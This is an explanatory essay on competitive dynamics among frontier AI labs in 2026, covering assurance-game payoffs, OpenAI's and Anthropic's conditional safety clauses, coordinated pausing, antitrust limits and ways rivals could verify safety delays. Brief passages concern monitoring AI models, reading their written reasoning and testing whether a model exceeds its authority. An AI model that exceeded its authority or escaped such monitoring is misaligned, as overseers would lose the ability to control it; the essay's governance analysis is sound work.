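This is an assurance game. Each lab gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Let *q* be the probability a lab gives to its rival holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Holding back is at least as good as racing only if *q* is 2/3 or more. A lab that is 60% confident in its rival expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If the rival has the same doubts, both race and get 2 instead of 4.

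If racing alone instead has a payoff of 5, perhaps because a short lead would let a lab automate its research and stay ahead for good, then racing is worth 2 + 3*q*. This is more than 4*q* for every possible value of *q*, so a lab would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, which the labs can escape only by changing the payoffs, for example by penalizing racing.

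In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) treat safety as a collective action problem between companies and list five conditions that make cooperation easier. One is high trust, which means a high *q*. The other four correspond to the payoffs: a large shared benefit from cooperating, little harm to a company that cooperates alone, little advantage to one that defects alone, and a bad result for everyone if all defect. In this example, shifting any one of these payoffs by one unit in favor of cooperation lowers the confidence a lab needs from 67% to 50%. For instance, a lab that becomes convinced that racing is dangerous for everyone needs less trust in its rival before it will hold back.

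The more competitors a lab has, the more it needs to trust each one. Suppose restraint benefits a lab only if all three of its rivals also hold back. If the lab is 80% confident that each will, independently of the others, it is 51% confident that all three will. To be about 66% confident in all three, it would need to be about 87% confident in each.

A lab also has to consider whether its rival trusts it. Suppose Lab A is 90% sure that Lab B would hold back if B trusted A, but thinks there is only a 70% chance that B trusts it. A's confidence that B will hold back is then 63%, just too low for A to hold back itself, so A races even though it thinks well of B's intentions.

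### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

A lab can reduce the risk of holding back alone by making a conditional commitment, a promise of restraint that weakens if rivals don't show the same restraint. The lab loses less by trying if it can stop holding back as soon as it sees a rival racing. In the example, if the payoff from holding back alone rises from 0 to 1, a lab needs only 50% confidence that its rival will also hold back. But the same escape clause gives the rival a reason to doubt that the restraint will last.

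The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements for a type of dangerous capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with that type of capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

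The clause is easy to defend if the danger is misuse. When attackers can already get help from a competitor's model, a strict filter at OpenAI prevents less harm. The rule about staying more protective should also stop two labs from repeatedly undercutting each other. But the rule sets OpenAI's minimum relative to a careless competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95 attacks in 100 and a rival's blocked 40, the rule alone would let OpenAI go down to 41. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would then prevent such a drop.

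OpenAI's public summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that "releases" such a system, but the full text also covers a rival that develops one. The difference may not matter much in practice, because OpenAI could hardly confirm what a rival had built in secret.

Some critics think the framework was weak even before anyone used the exception. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written soon after the update, criticizes how the framework handles the level of assurance safeguards must provide and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut the time for safety reviews. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may be changed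 or removed.

### Anthropic's "significant lead"

Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge had applied whenever the company could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes three narrower promises in an appendix about competitors.

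- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
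- If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress and seems likely to accelerate it further. METR's autumn estimate that Anthropic's speed had doubled sounds close to the second test, but it used a different baseline.

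None of the promises requires a delay in the leading labs' current situation, a close race in which at least one competitor's safety is doubtful. The promise to delay while holding a lead also applies only briefly, because a delay uses up the lead. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and considered anything under one month insignificant, the promise would cover a delay of at most two months, or less if a rival sped up.

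Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to do more than the policy requires, including pausing development in any circumstances it thinks appropriate. The November training delay looks like a use of that freedom, since Amodei described it as voluntary.

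*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the policy change, says that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The post accepts that people easily got the impression of an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Commenters on the post's LessWrong copy disagreed about an earlier essay on such commitments. One thought it would be odd to read the essay's promise to delay "if needed" as implicitly depending on what other groups did, but acknowledged that the essay also discussed escape clauses.

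Max Tegmark, founder of the AI-risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, rejects the idea that companies are merely victims of the race. He told Axios for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Nathan Calvin included the new policy in a list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also accused the company of saying "you can't do safety from second place". A lab that believes this has a lot to lose by holding back, because losing the lead would also mean losing its influence over safety. Amodei takes a milder position in a footnote to his November essay, where he writes that a company that isn't in front can still draw others towards better practices, though less powerfully.

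OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can prove that a rival is careless. When Anthropic is not clearly ahead, it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Since labs know little about one another, OpenAI's exception and Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals should both rarely apply. OpenAI's wording is therefore firmer on this point, although its clause covers only the safeguards for particular capabilities, while Anthropic's promises cover delays to development in general.

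Rivals may not want to rely on either text for long. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July. It described several changes as clarifications, but a competitor planning a year ahead would have to guess what the next version will contain.

### Who matched whom in 2026?

The summer's open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from employees and committed no company to anything.

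At a staff meeting in September, Altman said OpenAI could potentially coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other labs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. He acknowledged that agreement might be difficult because competitors could refuse. That same week, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power, so a suspicious rival could have seen a slowdown as convenient for OpenAI.

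OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further a few days earlier. According to Axios, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His statement included OpenAI, which makes it harder to dismiss as an attack on a rival.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, the day after Bloomberg's report. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's), that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. It agreed to an assessment by METR in October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

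On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties for breaking it and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Amodei noted that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already promised.

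| Step | Who is committed | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No company | Asks for a way to impose one |
| Altman's remarks to staff | No company | Possible, if other labs join |
| Amodei's first essay | Anthropic, on embedded evaluators | None yet |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | None |
| Amodei's second essay | Anthropic, on a 14-day wait | 60 to 90 days, if Congress agrees |
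| OpenAI's November proposal | No company yet | At shared capability thresholds |

By the end of November, labs had found it easier to match one another's commitments on inspection than on development speed. A company that accepts an auditor can keep developing at its usual rate, so it loses little if a rival's auditor turns out to be less strict. But if it accepts a limit on development speed and its rival doesn't, it loses ground every week.

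### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for any significantly more capable model, with a government agency able to extend it. The rule would target recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants for everyone. The gap makes sense in an assurance game, because restraint is less risky for a company when the law also binds its competitors.

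In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. The group's model predicts when AI will fully automate AI research and when, later, it will be able to do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
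|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continues | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures are medians of wide ranges. The first row also assumes that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, during which other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If he is roughly right, the delay that received most of the attention has much less effect on the race than the waiting period would.

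A competitor would find a difference between Amodei's essay and Anthropic's lobbying. Anthropic had earlier given a few congressional offices a draft bill, which then leaked. The bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said ideas such as pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that a company that circulates a weak draft sets the starting point for negotiations. Calvin complained that the draft would also override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei opposed broad measures of that kind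 in the November essay.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. The proposal was probably prepared beforehand, because it builds on an essay Pachocki published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Labs would also have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main test at the first threshold would be whether the developer can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI argues that shared standards would let progress continue without penalising the more careful companies.

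The thresholds would rely mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives the correct next piece a probability of 1 in 10 each time has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and published its own models' perplexity results over time, even though they are commercially sensitive.

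InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Pachocki acknowledges perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because labs divide text into different units. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 16. A model that treats the word as one unit has a perplexity of 16 on it, while a model that splits it into two units has a perplexity of 4, although it predicted the word no better. Labs could avoid this by agreeing on the same text and unit, such as the character. Competitors would still have to trust the measurements, and TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's figures came from internal code that outsiders couldn't check. OpenAI also left open who would enforce its proposed limits.

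The two proposals could work together. Amodei's would control how soon a lab may use a new model for research, and OpenAI's would control when it may build a stronger one. But the two companies proposed different rules on the same day, and a rival may suspect that each company prefers the rule it would find easiest to follow.

### What if Chinese labs don't slow down?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't, and that if they pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Amodei objects to a complete halt partly because he, too, fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

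Chinese competition can make American labs less confident that the others will hold back, even when they trust each other's intentions. If both hold back and a Chinese lab catches up, their restraint achieves less. Suppose this lowers the payoff for mutual restraint in the example at the start from 4 to 3. Each American lab would then have to be completely certain that the other would hold back before doing so itself, and if the payoff fell below 3, neither would hold back.

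How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. A waiting period that postponed automated AI research by two months would fit within the American lead, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months at most. White-collar automation would be delayed by an estimated five months at most, which would use up most of a six-month lead. A delay can also protect the lead if the lab uses the time to improve security. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its postponement, and fixing such flaws makes it harder for a foreign government to steal a model.

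Lifland accepts that China limits what American labs can do alone, but he concludes that the countries need an agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. Bessent would presumably see the same pause as helping a competitor. They disagree partly about whether China would respond to American restraint with its own, and Bessent's remark is a prediction about China's response rather than evidence of it.

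OpenAI argued for international standards in September, saying they could solve collective action problems and should cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Including open models is important because Chinese labs release many of their best models with open weights.

### Pausing together

*Coordinated pausing* (2023) sets out a five-step scheme for competitors to stop at the same time. Alaga and Schuett wrote it while at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

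1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and does the same with similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and take the same measures with their own similar models.
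4. The developer isolates the dangerous model, protects it from theft, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme stops work only after a specific discovery. It also addresses the fear of holding back alone, because one lab's discovery stops work at all of them. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

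The scheme would have demanded a lot of the labs in 2026. When Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI and Google would have had to stop work on any similar model. When OpenAI reached the same conclusion about Astra in August, Anthropic might have had to restrict Fable 5, which was already on sale. Instead, each lab decided for itself what to hold back.

Distrust could weaken the scheme in several ways. A lab that expects to stop if its model fails has a reason to test it less rigorously. The lab must also report its own failure, and competitors may suspect that a trailing lab is reporting a failure to make its rivals pause. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as a "similar" model and how dangerous a capability must be, so a reluctant competitor could claim that its model is different. Fudenberg and Koh's work on deployment lags suggests that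 hidden progress makes cheating more attractive. Alaga and Schuett propose whistleblower programmes and outside investigators with access to documents, staff and meetings. To make a pause less expensive, they also advise labs to plan other uses for idle chips and avoid promising release dates.

### The antitrust obstacle

Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as an obstacle. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar ban. When companies agree to stop developing products, they restrict what customers can buy, whatever their reasons. They may also have to tell one another about unreleased models, which competitors normally keep secret.

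The legal risk depends on which of Alaga and Schuett's four versions the labs choose.

| Version | Assurance for rivals | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab pauses voluntarily, under public pressure | Low | Low, if each really decides alone |
| Labs agree together to pause under set conditions | Higher | Highest |
| Each lab contracts with the same auditor, who notifies the others | Higher | Probably lower than in a direct agreement |
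| The law requires testing and pausing | Highest, if enforced | Lowest |

The ratings are rough, and a court would look at the details. They suggest that labs face a dilemma, because the firmer their promises to one another, the more the arrangement resembles a cartel. The shared auditor reduces direct contact between labs, and Alaga and Schuett think a third party could avoid some of the antitrust concerns. But the agreement may still be unlawful if the labs use the auditor to coordinate.

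A statute would avoid most of the problem because labs obeying the law would not need an agreement with their competitors. This gives Amodei and Altman a practical reason to ask for common rules, as well as a possible commercial one. Neither the White House accord nor the November proposals settles how far labs may coordinate a slowdown before such a law exists. The suspicion of collusion is already public. Business Today ran the headline "AI safety or market control?" on a story about accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were slowing AI progress.

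### How much slower could a common rule be?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan compares a race between AI labs with a rule that binds them all. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use to make models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

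When the labs race, each spends half its computing power on capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If all three follow the common rule that is best for them together, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability is about 4%.

Each lab counts only its own share of the danger, and each wants to finish before the others. Gan finds that the second cause, the contest for the prize, usually matters more. It explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is changed to 25%, it explains 44%.

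One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than the common rule would, because the other two labs still create danger and compete for the prize. In Gan's baseline, the three labs contribute equally to the risk. If one cut its contribution to the level it would have under the common rule and the others changed nothing, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61%. In Gan's model the others slow down too, but only part of the way, so the probability falls below 61% but stays higher than under the common rule. Gan warns that with a different kind of prize, rivals might not slow down in response.

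The model also suggests why the White House accord might not slow anyone down. Audits can make each lab safer, but each lab still has as much to gain from speed as before. Even if every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline share, the probability of catastrophe in the race would fall only to about 54%.

These numbers describe a scenario and aren't a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, so the model doesn't independently confirm the group's concerns. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusted the strength of competition until the labs in the model chose to do so. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to make labs race this fast, but not that competition actually causes them to. If the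 takeoff at full speed took less than about 13 months, or the probability of catastrophe was below about 12%, no amount of competition would produce the assumed behaviour.

Other assumptions in the model favour delay: safety knowledge grows steadily with time, the danger ends when the takeoff does, and the labs gain nothing from serving customers along the way. Each lab also keeps the same research share throughout, whereas a real lab could wait until near the end to slow down, when most of the danger in the model arises.

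The common rule is also stricter than "pacing" might suggest. Gan's formula implies that for a 69-month takeoff, each lab must limit capability research to about 0.06% of its computing power, compared with 50% in the race. The labs still complete the takeoff because total computing power doubles every six months. The rule would add 51 months to the takeoff, at least four times Amodei's estimate of the American lead over Chinese labs. American labs could hardly accept it unless their Chinese competitors did too.

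## What would let a rival check that a delay is real?

A rival that doubts a safety delay has to check whether the work stopped, whether it stopped for the stated reason, whether the developer lost anything by stopping, and whether the developer continued much the same work in another form. Evidence for one of these often doesn't help establish the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
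|---|---|---|
| The work stopped | Records of what the lab's chips were running | The lab may have chips that the inspector doesn't know about |
| It stopped for the stated reason | Full test results, and messages from before the decision | The lab may have had a second reason |
| Stopping cost something | A schedule fixed before the delay, and proof that chips and data were ready | An unrealistic schedule makes any start look late |
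| The work didn't continue in another form | Records of all large jobs, including reinforcement learning | Staff may label capability research as safety research |

### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded evaluator could in principle check all four claims by looking at the training schedule, reading the messages that led to a decision and asking engineers what they are working on. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators it had promised to admit. He also wants legislation to put evaluators in other AI companies, according to WPXI.

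How much a competitor can learn from an evaluator depends on the evaluator's agreement with the lab. An evaluator who has full access but can't publish anything can help the lab manage its own risks, but can't reassure anyone else. To reassure others, the evaluator would have to be free to say publicly whether a promised delay took place, and whether the lab refused access or ended the arrangement early. Even then, a dishonest lab might hide a project, and evaluators who work beside the same people for months may come to sympathise with them.

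METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public guide to the terms a lab will accept for outside review, because it gave outsiders unusually deep access and its results are public. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the review began well before the embedded evaluators and is separate from them.

### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

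METR's team spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the information available to the team included test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing used in training, records of spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the agreed scope left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of information.

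METR then compared how fast the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the interviews and other data, METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of handling the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

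Data on unreleased models made a large difference to what a rival could infer. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data covered three unreleased models. One finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. Anthropic was therefore still completing training runs around the time of its summer pause. That is consistent with its claim to have paused only the riskier training environments, but a competitor that assumed all training had stopped would have been badly wrong.

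METR also found a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it knew. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but a reader would probably have imagined a number well short of two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

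METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe. It also says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Competitors could not have reached that view from the public version of the risk report alone.

### Can a rival trust the evaluator?

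METR's record suggests that it doesn't go easy on the labs it evaluates, though a suspicious competitor has two reasons to worry that it will. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but KSL reports that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also uses for its own research. It also needs labs to keep inviting it. Even so, in May, METR (2026) publicly judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and Anthropic gave the group more access that summer.

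Redaction is a bigger problem, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. A rival can therefore see where evidence is missing, but has to rely on METR's account of what that evidence showed.

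METR's review took 11 weeks, though it was about speed and wasn't meant to verify a delay. An evaluator who started a similar review on the day a lab announced a six-week delay would finish five weeks after the work had resumed. Evaluators need to be inside the lab already to check a short delay while it is happening.

### When labs test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned as its own in the simulated settings it used. A company has little commercial reason to praise a competitor, so this finding is more believable than a criticism would have been.

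A rival that tests a model can check the reason for a delay, but not whether training stopped. If OpenAI had let Anthropic test GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, Anthropic could have checked whether the model exceeded its authority. But the 2025 tests covered models that anyone could already buy. Letting a rival test an unreleased model would also show it how good the model is, and the rival would have a reason to exaggerate any faults it found. An outside evaluator running both labs' tests would avoid most of these problems.

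### Statements with legal consequences

Under American securities law, investors can sue over a false statement in a share prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them, as long as the statement would matter to a reasonable investor. They generally have to show intent or recklessness to win a fraud case over statements made elsewhere, such as Amodei's announcement after the share sale. Anthropic's prospectus disclosures about the delay therefore deserve more trust than the same statements in an essay.

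Legal liability is a limited deterrent to a false statement about a delay. Investors who sue over a prospectus can recover only what they lost, and any loss above the offering price doesn't count. Anthropic's shares closed well above their $83 offering price on the day of Amodei's essay, so someone who had bought in the offering would have had no loss to claim, even if the statement about the delay had been false. The company would be exposed if the price later fell below $83. Regulators can act before investors lose money, but their cases are slow, and a rival has to plan its next model within weeks.

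A prospectus is also written to protect the company. The company's lawyers will include a delay that might hurt revenue, but they have no duty to describe what else the researchers did during it. A prospectus is therefore good evidence that the company rescheduled a training run, weaker evidence that the delay was costly, and almost no evidence that similar work stopped.

Employees can provide some of the evidence a rival needs. Hundreds of people at a frontier lab may know whether a large training run has started, and a public claim they know is false gives them a reason to speak. An employee who reports a false prospectus could also qualify for a reward from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million.

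Silence from a lab's staff is weak evidence that a delay is real. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the delay is fake, and a 50% chance that an insider would expose a fake delay within six months. After six months without a leak, the rival should lower its estimate that the delay is fake to about 18%. The drop should be smaller if the lab divides up information so that few people see the whole schedule.

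Staff can more reliably report whether something happened than how large its effect was. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, while METR's estimate of the company's overall pace only about doubled. Both could be true, because people can get much faster at their own tasks without the whole project speeding up as much. But a rival that treated the employees' figure as a measure of Anthropic's progress would be needlessly alarmed.

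### Comparing models by perplexity

Rivals would rely less on one another's claims if every lab published the same measurement of its models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and reports OpenAI's scores on company code kept out of training. OpenAI later based its suggested thresholds on perplexity.

The published figures are logarithms, so the differences look tiny. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a reader can convert each score into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next piece of code.

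| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began resolving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki suggests that before labs pass an agreed score, they should have, for example, a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that another developer had agreed to the proposal.

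Different labs' scores are hard to compare, partly because the labs divide text into different units. A lab that had trained on code resembling OpenAI's would also do well on OpenAI's test without having a more capable model. Even OpenAI's own scores may not be comparable with one another. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change, made after GPT-4, in how OpenAI's models divide text. The researcher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, since OpenAI admits it had little test data.

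Mowshowitz suggests starting with each lab's own trend, which avoids most of these problems. A trend would also be enough to check a delay in pretraining. A flat best score from November to January would fit a lab's claim to have trained no new base model. The lab could cheat by leaving out its newest model, so an evaluator would have to confirm that the list of models was complete.

A flat score is much weaker evidence that a lab has stopped making progress. Perplexity reflects only pretraining, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mainly through later stages of training. A lab could therefore keep a promise about perplexity and still pull ahead.

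In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they do, and a lab under a cap would probably put more effort into the stages it didn't cover.

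### Watching the computers

Frontier training needs a very large number of chips running together for weeks or months, which gives inspectors something physical to monitor. A lab would first declare its data centres and chips. Inspectors would count the chips and compare the total with purchase records and electricity use. The lab would also keep a log of every large job, and inspectors could rerun short stretches of a few jobs to check the results against the log.

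Inspectors have to count a lab's chips and also tell whether those chips are training a model or serving customers. The second task is harder because in reinforcement learning a model generates huge amounts of text as it practises tasks, so much of the training looks to an outside monitor like answering customers. Inspectors could compare the activity with records of real customer traffic, but only if the lab let them see those records.

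The most detailed work on this problem concerns agreements between states. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, examines ways to confirm what a data centre is doing without exposing the models inside it. It assumes that some governments would try to cheat. Harack and colleagues think states could verify some agreements, but much of the necessary technology still needs development.

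In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a verified pause between two countries could last. In Gan's scenario, one country starts six months ahead. Both stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If one secretly restarts, the other has a limited time, which Gan calls the response window, to find out and respond.

In Gan's example, a follower that broke the agreement on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. This window shrinks during the pause, even though neither side's models improve, because the follower's computing power keeps growing. After two years the follower would have 16 times as much and would need only 5.74 months. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to detect cheating sooner, which requires more monitoring. The monitoring eventually costs more than the countries gain from cooperating,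 which happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months.

| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both sides do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

Gan's figures depend on assumed national payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so the estimates in months aren't predictions. The mechanism is more useful, and it also applies to companies, because a lab that pauses will usually keep adding chips. The effect is small for a six-week delay, in which computing power would rise by about 17% at Gan's growth rate. It would matter a great deal if labs agreed to pause for a year or more.

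American labs are also more alike than Gan's two countries. When Gan gives the follower the same computing power as the leader but keeps it six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Labs only a few months apart would therefore need especially fast checks.

Other parts of the analysis apply less well to companies. A government can order inspections at home and threaten another government with a response. A company can do neither to a competitor, so it would need a contract, a shared auditor or a law. Checking companies is easier in one respect, because many of them rent their computing. A cloud provider already knows roughly how many chips a customer is using and could confirm the number to an auditor. This arrangement is awkward when the provider is also a rival, as Google is to Anthropic.

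### A clearing house for warnings and schedules

Computer security has a routine for sharing dangerous information among competitors. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software reports it privately, the affected companies get time to fix it, and the details become public later. Sometimes a coordinating body receives the report and contacts every company that needs to know.

Labs could set up a similar clearing house for hazards in AI models. A lab that delayed a model would give it the full test results and the dates and scope of the delay. The clearing house would check these and send other labs enough detail to test for the same fault, without revealing which lab had found it or how strong that lab's model was. It would publish a fuller account after an agreed period. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes an independent group that would do part of this job, and OpenAI's *AI progress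 and recommendations* calls on labs to share safety research and what they learn from it.

If labs had to register their tests before running them, the clearing house could also catch a lab that submitted only its most alarming result. This would remove one of the main reasons rivals doubt unverified warnings.

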